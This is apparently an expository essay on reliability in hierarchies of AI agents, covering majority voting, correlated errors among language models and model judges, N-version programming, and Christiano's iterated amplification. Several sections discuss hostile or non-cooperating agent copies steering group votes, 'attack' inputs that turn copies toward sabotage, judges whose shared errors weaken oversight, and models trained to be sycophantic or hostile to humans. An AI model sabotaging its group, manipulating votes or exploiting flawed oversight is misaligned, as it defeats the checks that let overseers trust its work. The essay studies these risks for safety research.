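The system also discarded answers before the vote if they ran past 750 tokens or did not follow the required format. In early tests, the researchers had used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but they found that bad formatting often meant the model had become confused earlier. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%. One agent misread the position, concluded that three moves were legal when the strategy should have allowed only one, and kept revisiting the question until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such answers hardly changed the average error rate,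 because they were rare. More importantly, it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is when a wrong move can win the vote.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they tested. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars. Each move took at least three answers, so the run needed more than 3.1 million, but few moves needed many more than three. Move 10,241 needed the most votes, at 18. In the wrong answers the researchers published for that move, the model had mistaken the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top.

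Small steps were essential to keeping the cost down. When agents make many moves at once, two answers agree only if every move matches, which is rare over long runs. According to the paper's cost formula, agents that made 10,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much in total, even with an error rate of one in a thousand.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to divide the task. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines, so an agent could do its job without any other context. Each move had exactly one right answer, so ordinary software could count the votes by looking for exact matches. That software made practically no mistakes, so the limit von Neumann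 found for fallible voters did not apply. Exact matching does not work where many different answers would be acceptable, but checkers can instead vote on whether to approve an answer, as Watts and Sokol propose in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a very long plan, and left open how many important tasks can be divided into such small pieces. In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated down to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six digits.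 This is closer to real delegation because the system had to find its own subtasks, but multiplication, like the Towers of Hanoi, has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing it up.

### Copies and different jobs

The inputs in most delegation trees are meant to differ, unlike those in a vote, which are all meant to be the same. If five inspectors each rate a different bridge, four correct ratings do not help their engineer find the fifth, wrong one. Likewise, in He's model of agent trees, no other branch can restore a finding that a summary leaves out.

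The same organization chart can therefore describe two different systems. Suppose an engineer has five inspectors, each wrong 5% of the time. If all five rate the same bridge and she takes the majority, she is wrong 0.12% of the time. If they rate five different bridges and she needs every rating to be right, she fails 22.6% of the time. Von Neumann drew the same distinction between components. A component whose inputs should agree can reduce error, but one whose inputs carry different messages adds error with each operation.

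Fan-out alone does not correct errors, and a principal who wants redundancy has to take delegates away from other work or pay for more. With 125 inspectors, the ministry can send one to each of the 125 bridges and expect about six wrong ratings. If it sends three to each bridge instead, it can cover only 41 bridges and will probably rate all of them correctly, leaving 84 uninspected.

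## Shared errors: when separate members fail together

Suppose the three inspectors who vote on a bridge all learned to judge corrosion from the same handbook, which is wrong about one kind of steel. On bridges made of that steel, all three give the same wrong rating, and their engineer sees a unanimous verdict. This is a common-cause failure, an error that supposedly separate members make together because they share a source.

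### A vote with a common cause

Suppose each inspector is still wrong 5% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from the handbook. All three are then wrong together with probability 1%. Otherwise each errs independently with probability 0.04/0.99, or 4.04%, which keeps the total at 5%. The majority is wrong with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.0404² − 2 × 0.0404³) = 1.47%.

That is twice the rate for independent inspectors, and extra inspectors hardly help.

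| Inspectors per bridge | Wrong verdicts, all errors independent | Wrong verdicts, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% |

However large a panel is, its error rate cannot fall below the 1% that its members share. For a ministry that sends three inspectors to each of 41 bridges, these shared errors lower the chance of getting every rating right from 74% to 54%.

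In a chain where every hand-over must succeed, shared errors instead make failure less likely. Ten independent hand-overs with a 5% error rate fail 40.1% of the time. If a fifth of those errors affect all ten hand-overs at once, the chain fails 34.5% of the time, because ten errors in one result do no more harm than one.

Von Neumann's result that a circuit can stay reliable at any depth also depends on the copies failing independently. When an error hits every copy in a tier, the next tier receives unanimous wrong reports and has no correct one to compare them with. Voting still slows the growth of error with depth, but if each tier has its own 1% chance of such an error, roughly a tenth of the results are wrong after ten tiers.

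### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had hoped to build reliable systems by N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program for the same task and the system follows the output that most of the programs produce. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more inputs.

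Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so studying at different universities did not prevent students from making shared errors.

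Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result, arguing that Knight and Leveson's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults is weak evidence about independence. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs in which the hypothesis of independence was also rejected, although the process was close to UCLA's and one of the critics was on the team.

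The dispute was about how much voting would help, and Knight and Leveson never concluded that it was useless. In their data, voting among groups of three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of these failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson also thought difficulty might explain the shared faults they found, but they did not blame ambiguity.

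Voting in threes cut the agents' average number of failures from 387 to 131, but few trios were near that average. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The others must have averaged about 416 failures, close to the total number of inputs on which any two programs failed together. Whether voting helped therefore depended almost entirely on whether two of the three programs shared the main fault.

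### Inputs that are hard for everyone

People who never meet can still fail together, because some problems are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. On any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

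P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If programs failed independently, the probability that they fail together would equal the first term alone. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even very reliable programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts, if their few failures all occur on the same hard inputs.

Voting can increase errors on the hardest inputs. Suppose one bridge in 20 has a hidden defect that 60% of inspectors misjudge, while they misjudge only 2.1% of the other bridges. Each inspector is then wrong 5% of the time overall. A majority vote of three inspectors is wrong 3.4% of the time, and a vote of nine is wrong 3.7% of the time. A huge panel would misjudge every bridge with a hidden defect and no others, so it would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as one inspector.

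Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a distribution they considered reasonable, in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and at most 10% of programs fail on any one of the remaining inputs. Under that distribution, it takes 17 versions to get the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

Testing can't settle whether the programs in a very reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, a majority vote among the programs fails about three times in ten billion hours. If the programs actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no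 joint failure, and the engineers would keep an estimated failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### The same wrong answer from different models

Language models learn from overlapping text, so we have good reason to expect them to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first collection, where random choice would give 33%. In the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other.

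More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Selection might explain part of this, because accurate models mainly miss the hardest questions and those with a faulty answer key, where one "wrong" option may be unusually attractive.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

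similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

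Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Eckhardt and Lee's mechanism probably affects any group of models, but something else appears to make capable models more alike. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but the study did not establish its cause.

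Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

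A vote also can't choose an answer that nobody gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model based on how often pairs erred together predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of problems. Chen proves that such pairwise figures cannot determine how often a whole group fails, so a developer has to count those failures directly. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some of the failures may be grading errors, since Chen had already replaced an automatic grader that mis-scored several models.

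### Models judging models

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model checks another. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when they differed from its own incorrect ones.

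Goel and colleagues had nine models judge for themselves whether written answers were correct. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to prevent this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges preferred models from their own family in all four families it tested.

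Developers often use panels of judges to even out such biases. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a common estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored shared errors.

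*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and that unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared. A principal who reads "all nine reviewers approved" learns little from the number nine unless someone has measured how the reviewers' errors overlap.

### Which differences reduce the overlap

Using different models is the easiest remedy, and it helps a little. In one of Chen's tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. A diverse group also beat repeated answers from one model when the members were of similar quality. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models making rough numerical estimates tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, whether or not they came from one family. The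 correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Asking one model repeatedly averages out its random variation but does not remove this shared bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families did not make judges' errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

Using different methods has done little to reduce shared errors so far. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving each voter a different strategy for solving mathematics problems, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not improve the votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judging model. In 82 of 83 cases where the other model was confident but wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong one. Mistakes in the reference labels could explain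 some of that agreement.

The number of possible answers also matters. If the only ratings are "sound" and "unsound", two wrong inspectors necessarily agree. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) considered independent members who choose among r possible answers and spread their errors evenly among the wrong ones. They showed that adding members makes the vote more reliable as long as each member is right more than 1/r of the time. With ten possible answers, 11% accuracy would be enough. They also noted that if errors concentrate on one wrong answer, the vote behaves as if there were fewer choices. The Colombian law questions are close to that case.

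Giving members different information has better support. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a false statement did far less damage when some agents still had the true text. Likewise, an inspector with an ultrasound scanner could find a defect that three people looking from the road would all miss. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies the idea to panels that judge factual claims from memory. When a panel accepts a claim but the risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against sources. If all the sources copy one mistaken page, this check will only confirm the error.

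Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of examples with trusted answers, to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes judges share. The developer can then decide how much to trust the judges' agreement and which voting rule to use, although this doesn't make the judges more independent.

Formal proof offers a way to avoid relying on independent failures. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) considers a complex program with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Either can put the system into a safe state. If the complex program fails on a random demand with probability p, and the backup has any fault with probability q, then both fail with probability at most p × q. The probabilities can be multiplied because the backup either has a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, and a hard demand cannot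 change that. The bound allows for the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails every time the complex program does.

Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If assessors gave a simple backup a 1% chance of containing a fault, the two would fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessors must still justify both numbers, and a single mistaken belief could make both too optimistic.

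In a hierarchy of agents, a short, formally verified program could check that regional repair costs add up to the national total. It would not share a language model's typical errors, but it could not determine whether a bridge is sound. Verification also shows only that a program meets its specification, and Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to the specification itself.

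## Reliability amplification: can ability grow faster than error?

A developer can use a hierarchy to train a stronger model and then discard the hierarchy. Errors can still build up from one round of training to the next. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in 2016 and proposed voting as a remedy. Whether voting works depends on how many failures it prevents and how much it reduces ability.

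### Training a model to imitate a department

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method intended for tasks too large for any person to do or even to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Because nobody can supply correct answers for a model to copy, a person splits the question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The developer then trains the model to give the same final answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can answer harder questions.

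Suppose the head of the roads department could copy her staff. She writes reports with the help of five novices, and a trainee studies the reports until he can write one alone. Five copies of the trainee then help her with larger reports, and the next trainee learns to write those. After enough rounds, one trainee can do the work of thousands of officials, although she has never worked with more than five helpers at a time.

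Each round adds a tier to the imaginary department that the trainee replaces. Christiano named the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he could question the machine. The imitated Hugh has a machine of his own, and so on, so the hierarchy has no lowest tier. A comment on Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* points out that each step towards this limit takes another round of training, so no developer can reach it.

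The trained model has no tiers. Christiano and colleagues expect it may answer in a completely different way from the person who split up the questions. That could make it far more efficient than a tree of copies, but it also means nobody can trace a mistake to the tier where it began.

### How repetition multiplies failures

Christiano was less concerned about slips than about agents that stop cooperating with their principal. He assumed that an agent is well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. In the worst case, one hostile copy spoils the work of the whole group. If ten copies contribute to an answer, the group then fails with probability

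1 − (1 − ε)^10,

which is close to 10ε when ε is small. The next model imitates the group, including its failures, and ten copies of that model contribute to the next answer. A model that starts with one failure in 10,000 reaches 0.1% after one round, 1% after two, 9.5% after three and 63% after four. This is the p^k calculation again, with an exponent that grows tenfold in every round.

### Three agents and a vote

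Christiano proposed replacing each copy with a group of three agents, who discuss the question and each propose an action. They then vote, approving as many proposals as they like, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Two hostile agents can win the vote, but a group contains two or more with a probability of only about 3ε². Exactly one hostile agent is much more likely, at about 3ε. If the group simply chose one of the three proposals at random, it would choose the hostile one a third of the time and fail as often as a single agent. The vote therefore helps only if the other two can recognise good proposals better than chance. Let q be the probability that a lone hostile agent's proposal wins. The group then fails with a probability of roughly

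3εq + 3ε².

At ε = 1%, that is about 1% if q is one third, 0.33% if q is one tenth and 0.03% if q is zero.

When q is zero, the vote is as good as a majority vote of three independent inspectors. The figures below assume that q is zero, that every round delegates to ten groups of three, and that each new model imitates the result perfectly, so they describe a best case.

| Round | No vote, starting at 1% | Vote, starting at 1% | Vote, starting at 5% |
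|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 0.027% | 13.2% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 38.8% |

A full round, including the vote, turns an error rate of ε into about 30ε², which is smaller than ε only when ε is below roughly 3.5%. The error rate therefore falls for a model that starts at 1% but rises for one that starts at 5%.

Imitation is never perfect, and the person who combines the answers also makes mistakes. Christiano noted that both set a lower limit on the failure rate. If they add new failures at a rate of η per round, a failure rate of ε becomes about 30ε² + η after one round. The failure rate can settle only if η is below 1/120, or 0.83%. At η = 0.5%, it settles at about 0.6%, provided it starts low enough. If η is above 0.83%, the failure rate climbs in every round, however reliable the first model was. Von Neumann's noisy circuits have the same kind of threshold.

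### Trading ability for reliability

The vote makes a group less able, because its members spend time on discussion that they could have spent on the question. Christiano argued that this need not matter in the best case. Suppose a vote removes as much ability as two rounds of delegation add. A developer can then delegate three times for every vote and still gain ability overall. The vote cuts the failure rate to 3ε², and the three delegations multiply that by up to 1,000. The result is at most 3,000ε², which is an improvement if ε is below one in 3,000. However much ability a vote removes, enough delegations will make up for it, and the failure rate will still fall if it starts low enough.

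He expected real votes to be worse. If a lone hostile agent sometimes wins, the term 3εq dominates once failures are rare, so the vote no longer squares the failure rate but only divides it by a constant, 1/(3q). A very reliable first model then gives no special advantage, and the outcome depends on a rate of exchange. Say that one delegation adds Δ′ to ability and multiplies failures by R′, while one vote subtracts Δ from ability and divides failures by R. Undoing the failures from one delegation takes log R′/log R votes, each of which costs Δ. Ability grows, with reliability at least constant, only if

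Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Suppose delegation adds three units of ability and multiplies failures by ten, and each vote reduces ability by one unit. If a lone hostile agent wins 10% of the time, each vote divides failures by 3.3, so offsetting the added failures from one delegation takes 1.9 votes, and a cycle of delegation and voting gains 1.1 units of ability. If the hostile agent wins 20% of the time, each vote divides failures by only 1.7, so the offset takes 4.5 votes and the cycle loses 1.5 units. The cycle breaks even when the hostile agent wins about 15% of the time.

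Christiano thought it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that some form of delegation would meet this condition. Nobody can check this numerically, because researchers have no agreed unit of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the wider scheme, wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could see no consistent set of choices under which the whole scheme worked, and that Christiano's replies to one difficulty seemed to make others worse.

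### What the vote takes for granted

Inspectors voting on a bridge's rating can agree because only one rating is correct, but a request for a repair plan has many good answers. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the well-intentioned agents cannot coordinate on one good answer, the bad one looks like any other proposal, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%.

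Long tasks make agreement harder still. Three directors might each plan a different ten-year repair programme, and the first step of one makes little sense as part of another. Once the group has taken one director's first step, it depends on her for the rest, and the others cannot replace her by a vote if she fails. Christiano concluded that the agents would have to develop a shared plan, including the reasoning behind it, so that the others could continue if one failed. He would also accept a plan shared by only two agents, as long as the third could judge between them if they later disagreed.

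The argument also holds only if the agents have roughly equal ability. About 3ε of groups contain a hostile agent, which can tip the vote towards the worse of the other two proposals even if it cannot get its own accepted. Agents of equal ability can counter this by favouring the better proposal, but a much cleverer hostile agent could steer them towards a plan with a flaw they cannot see. Christiano thought that probably no scheme could protect two people from a hostile superintelligence in their group.

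The agents must also discuss, criticise and vote in the time that one agent would have spent thinking. He did not know whether anything could make up for that lost thinking time. If the loss is large, Δ is large, and the exchange may not be worthwhile even when every vote is correct.

### Questions that make every copy fail

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument works only if failures are rare on every input. Voting raises the failure rate on a question that most copies get wrong, as it did for the bridges with hidden defects. Christiano answered that his definition already required this, since an agent counts as well-intentioned only if it behaves well on all inputs. Shah could not see what would make an agent turn hostile at random, regardless of the question, and thought it more natural for particular inputs to cause the failure.

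Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. An "attack" is an input that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Ten copies that read the same argument will all turn hostile, so the aim is to make attacks harder to find. He breaks up the input so that no single copy sees all of it. For example, if a copy goes wrong whenever it reads a certain phrase, other copies can each read one word of the phrase and answer questions about that word.

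The argument depends on measuring the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a random process for writing questions produces Q, so rarer questions are more complex. If the simplest attack is more complex than the small questions at the bottom of the tree, and every split produces simpler questions, the group can reduce a complex attack to harmless pieces. Splitting a question into 16 pieces produces simpler questions if a reader shown any one piece would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. For example, "When did the bridge open?" could be part of many larger questions.

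Testers could look for simple attacks directly. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could try about 200,000 a year. He thought that more staff, who selected promising questions to some extent, could feasibly run a search equivalent to 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if that search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he would not rely on there being no attacks among 10^30 questions.

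Breaking questions up limits what a group can do. If nobody in the group sees a whole French sentence, the group will translate it badly, and after enough splitting it may only be able to recommend a dictionary. The group can also misbehave when every member behaves well. One copy might innocently work out what the user wants, and another might innocently work out the most effective way to get it, while no copy asks whether the user would approve. Christiano later concluded that this method could not work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible.

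### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification, without a vote, on five small algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, the model received a rule that moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and had to predict where an item would be after as many as 63 moves. The program split a question about 32 moves into two: where the item is after 16 moves, and where an item in that position goes after 16 more. Each doubling added a level, and the hardest questions were five levels deep.

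The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 splits per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

Some accuracy was lost at every level. The model was always less accurate than the group it imitated. To answer a question one level deeper, the group needed several correct answers from the model, so it was slightly less accurate on those questions than the model was at its current level. But accuracy recovered after each increase in difficulty. As the model improved on 16-move questions, the group gave it better examples of 32-move answers.

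The experiments ran under very favourable conditions. The program never split a question badly, and the simplest questions always received correct answers. In a shortest-path task, the program also corrected some errors by comparing two candidate steps and keeping the better one. Nothing in the experiments behaved like a hostile agent. The experiments show that small, accidental errors can stay under control for a few levels when the instructions are perfect, but they do not test Christiano's exchange between ability and reliability.

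### Tests since 2018

In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn planned to test the effect of failures directly by adding them to the overseer, the group that the model learns from, and finding out when training makes them more or less common. The plan also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. A first report covered a tiny model and easy tasks. Encouragingly, the model became more reliable than its overseer. The other results either confirmed what Möhn already understood or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. According to *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Christiano's funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn left the field in 2020 with the project unfinished.

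Nobody appears to have run the full cycle of delegation, voting and training since then. In the closest experiments, a developer collects many answers from a model to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and trains the model by rewarding it for giving that answer. These experiments leave out delegation, the step that multiplies failures, so they can show only whether voting and training keep errors down without it.

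Shah's objection applies fully to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that, for questions with two possible answers, extra votes make the result more consistent but cannot correct an answer that the model usually gets wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often on harder questions, which is a problem for a method meant to reach them.

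Training can still correct errors that the vote leaves in place. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied how a training step on a large batch of questions changes a model. Less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the training step pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. This happens because right labels push the model in a shared direction, while wrong labels push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out.

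To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues deliberately reversed correct labels. Reversing up to 30% at random did not change the direction of training, but training was ruined when they reversed the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Christiano had expected something similar in 2016. He reasoned that an overseer that fails at random 1% of the time barely changes the average reward, so a model that learns from rewards should still avoid very bad actions. A model that imitates its overseer has less protection, although Möhn's small result suggests that it may have some.

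Even so, models trained on correct answers ended up ahead, and repeated training on votes can fail badly. Once a popular wrong answer earns rewards, the model gives it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes how this can make a model steadily more consistent instead of more accurate. Taking all the votes from a fixed earlier version of the model kept training stable and gave similar performance. Christiano and colleagues had used a milder version of this remedy in 2018, building their groups from a running average of recent models.

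Ability may also grow more slowly than the scheme needs. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions to string-manipulation problems, after an exact program had checked them. The model improved over successive rounds, but the gains did not accelerate, and the original model overtook it when both were given many attempts. Training had made existing ability easier to use but had not extended it. Delegation might do better, because a group of copies can solve problems that no single copy could. But if Δ′ shrinks from round to round, a cycle that is worthwhile at first will eventually stop being so.

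Bad intentions seem less likely than wrong answers to grow through imitation alone. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or hostility to humans, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits usually persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and the output usually became less coherent when they did. Growth became common when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. It mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model in each round, which developers could also do in iterated amplification.

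## Factored cognition: experiments in which each person sees only a piece

Iterated amplification requires splitting each question into smaller ones, and in the 2018 experiments a program always did this correctly. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or models could do it for real problems. Its strong form is that any task that consists of thinking can be split repeatedly until each piece takes one person about ten minutes and makes sense without the rest.

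The research organisation Ought ran most of the early experiments. Its *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. The copies provide 25 hours of work. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, this second layer adds about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

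Each piece has to be self-contained. For example, someone who has never seen the whole physics problem must be able to solve a piece of it, perhaps without knowing that it concerns physics. Real teams seldom work like this, since even the most junior inspector in the bridge ministry knows that the minister wants to repair bridges.

Splitting a task this finely allows two kinds of error. The first is an error within a piece, as when an inspector misjudges a crack she can see clearly. Another inspector may catch it. The second kind occurs when everyone does their own piece correctly but the answer is still wrong, because no one sees the whole. Suppose two engineers in neighbouring districts each close a bridge for repairs in May, after checking that traffic can use the bridge in the other district. Each decision is sensible given that district's files, but together they cut off the town in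 between. Redundancy would not help, because three engineers reading the same district's files would all vote for the closure.

### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. One example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over, and the relay continued until someone computed the right answer or the players stopped.

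The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The organisers thought a volunteer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. At that rate, volunteers working alone would have solved at least 32 in the same 48 hours.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called "Pandigital Step Numbers". One line of their program handled the first digit of each number wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. This was an error within a piece, since every player could see the faulty line and could in principle have fixed it. But finding the bug meant understanding the whole program, which took more than ten minutes, so cutting the work into small pieces had pushed the correction rate close to zero.

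Other chains went better. On a problem called "Prize Strings", the players quickly built on one another's work and found the answer. On another problem, their answer was off by only one part in a hundred million. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. That player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no knowledge of the larger problem.

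The organisers drew no firm conclusion. The players were new to the game and might have learned to split problems better with practice. They were also divided among so many problems that each problem got only about seven turns on average, and only 25 of the chains involved more than five people. The choice of problems, the mix of players and the software might each have caused some of the failures. The organisers did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, so they said only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person working alone.

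The relay was also a loose test of the hypothesis because the work passed along a single chain instead of branching, and every player could read the original problem. The short turns may have mattered more than the division of labour. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that one difficult problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay, because explaining work to someone else is hard. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

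### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people can check an argument when each sees only a piece of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using a claim tree. A depth-0 tree has only the claim. A depth-1 tree adds quotations from the review that support the claim directly. In a depth-2 tree, the claim rests on subclaims, each supported by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

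The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. The system used a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

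| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
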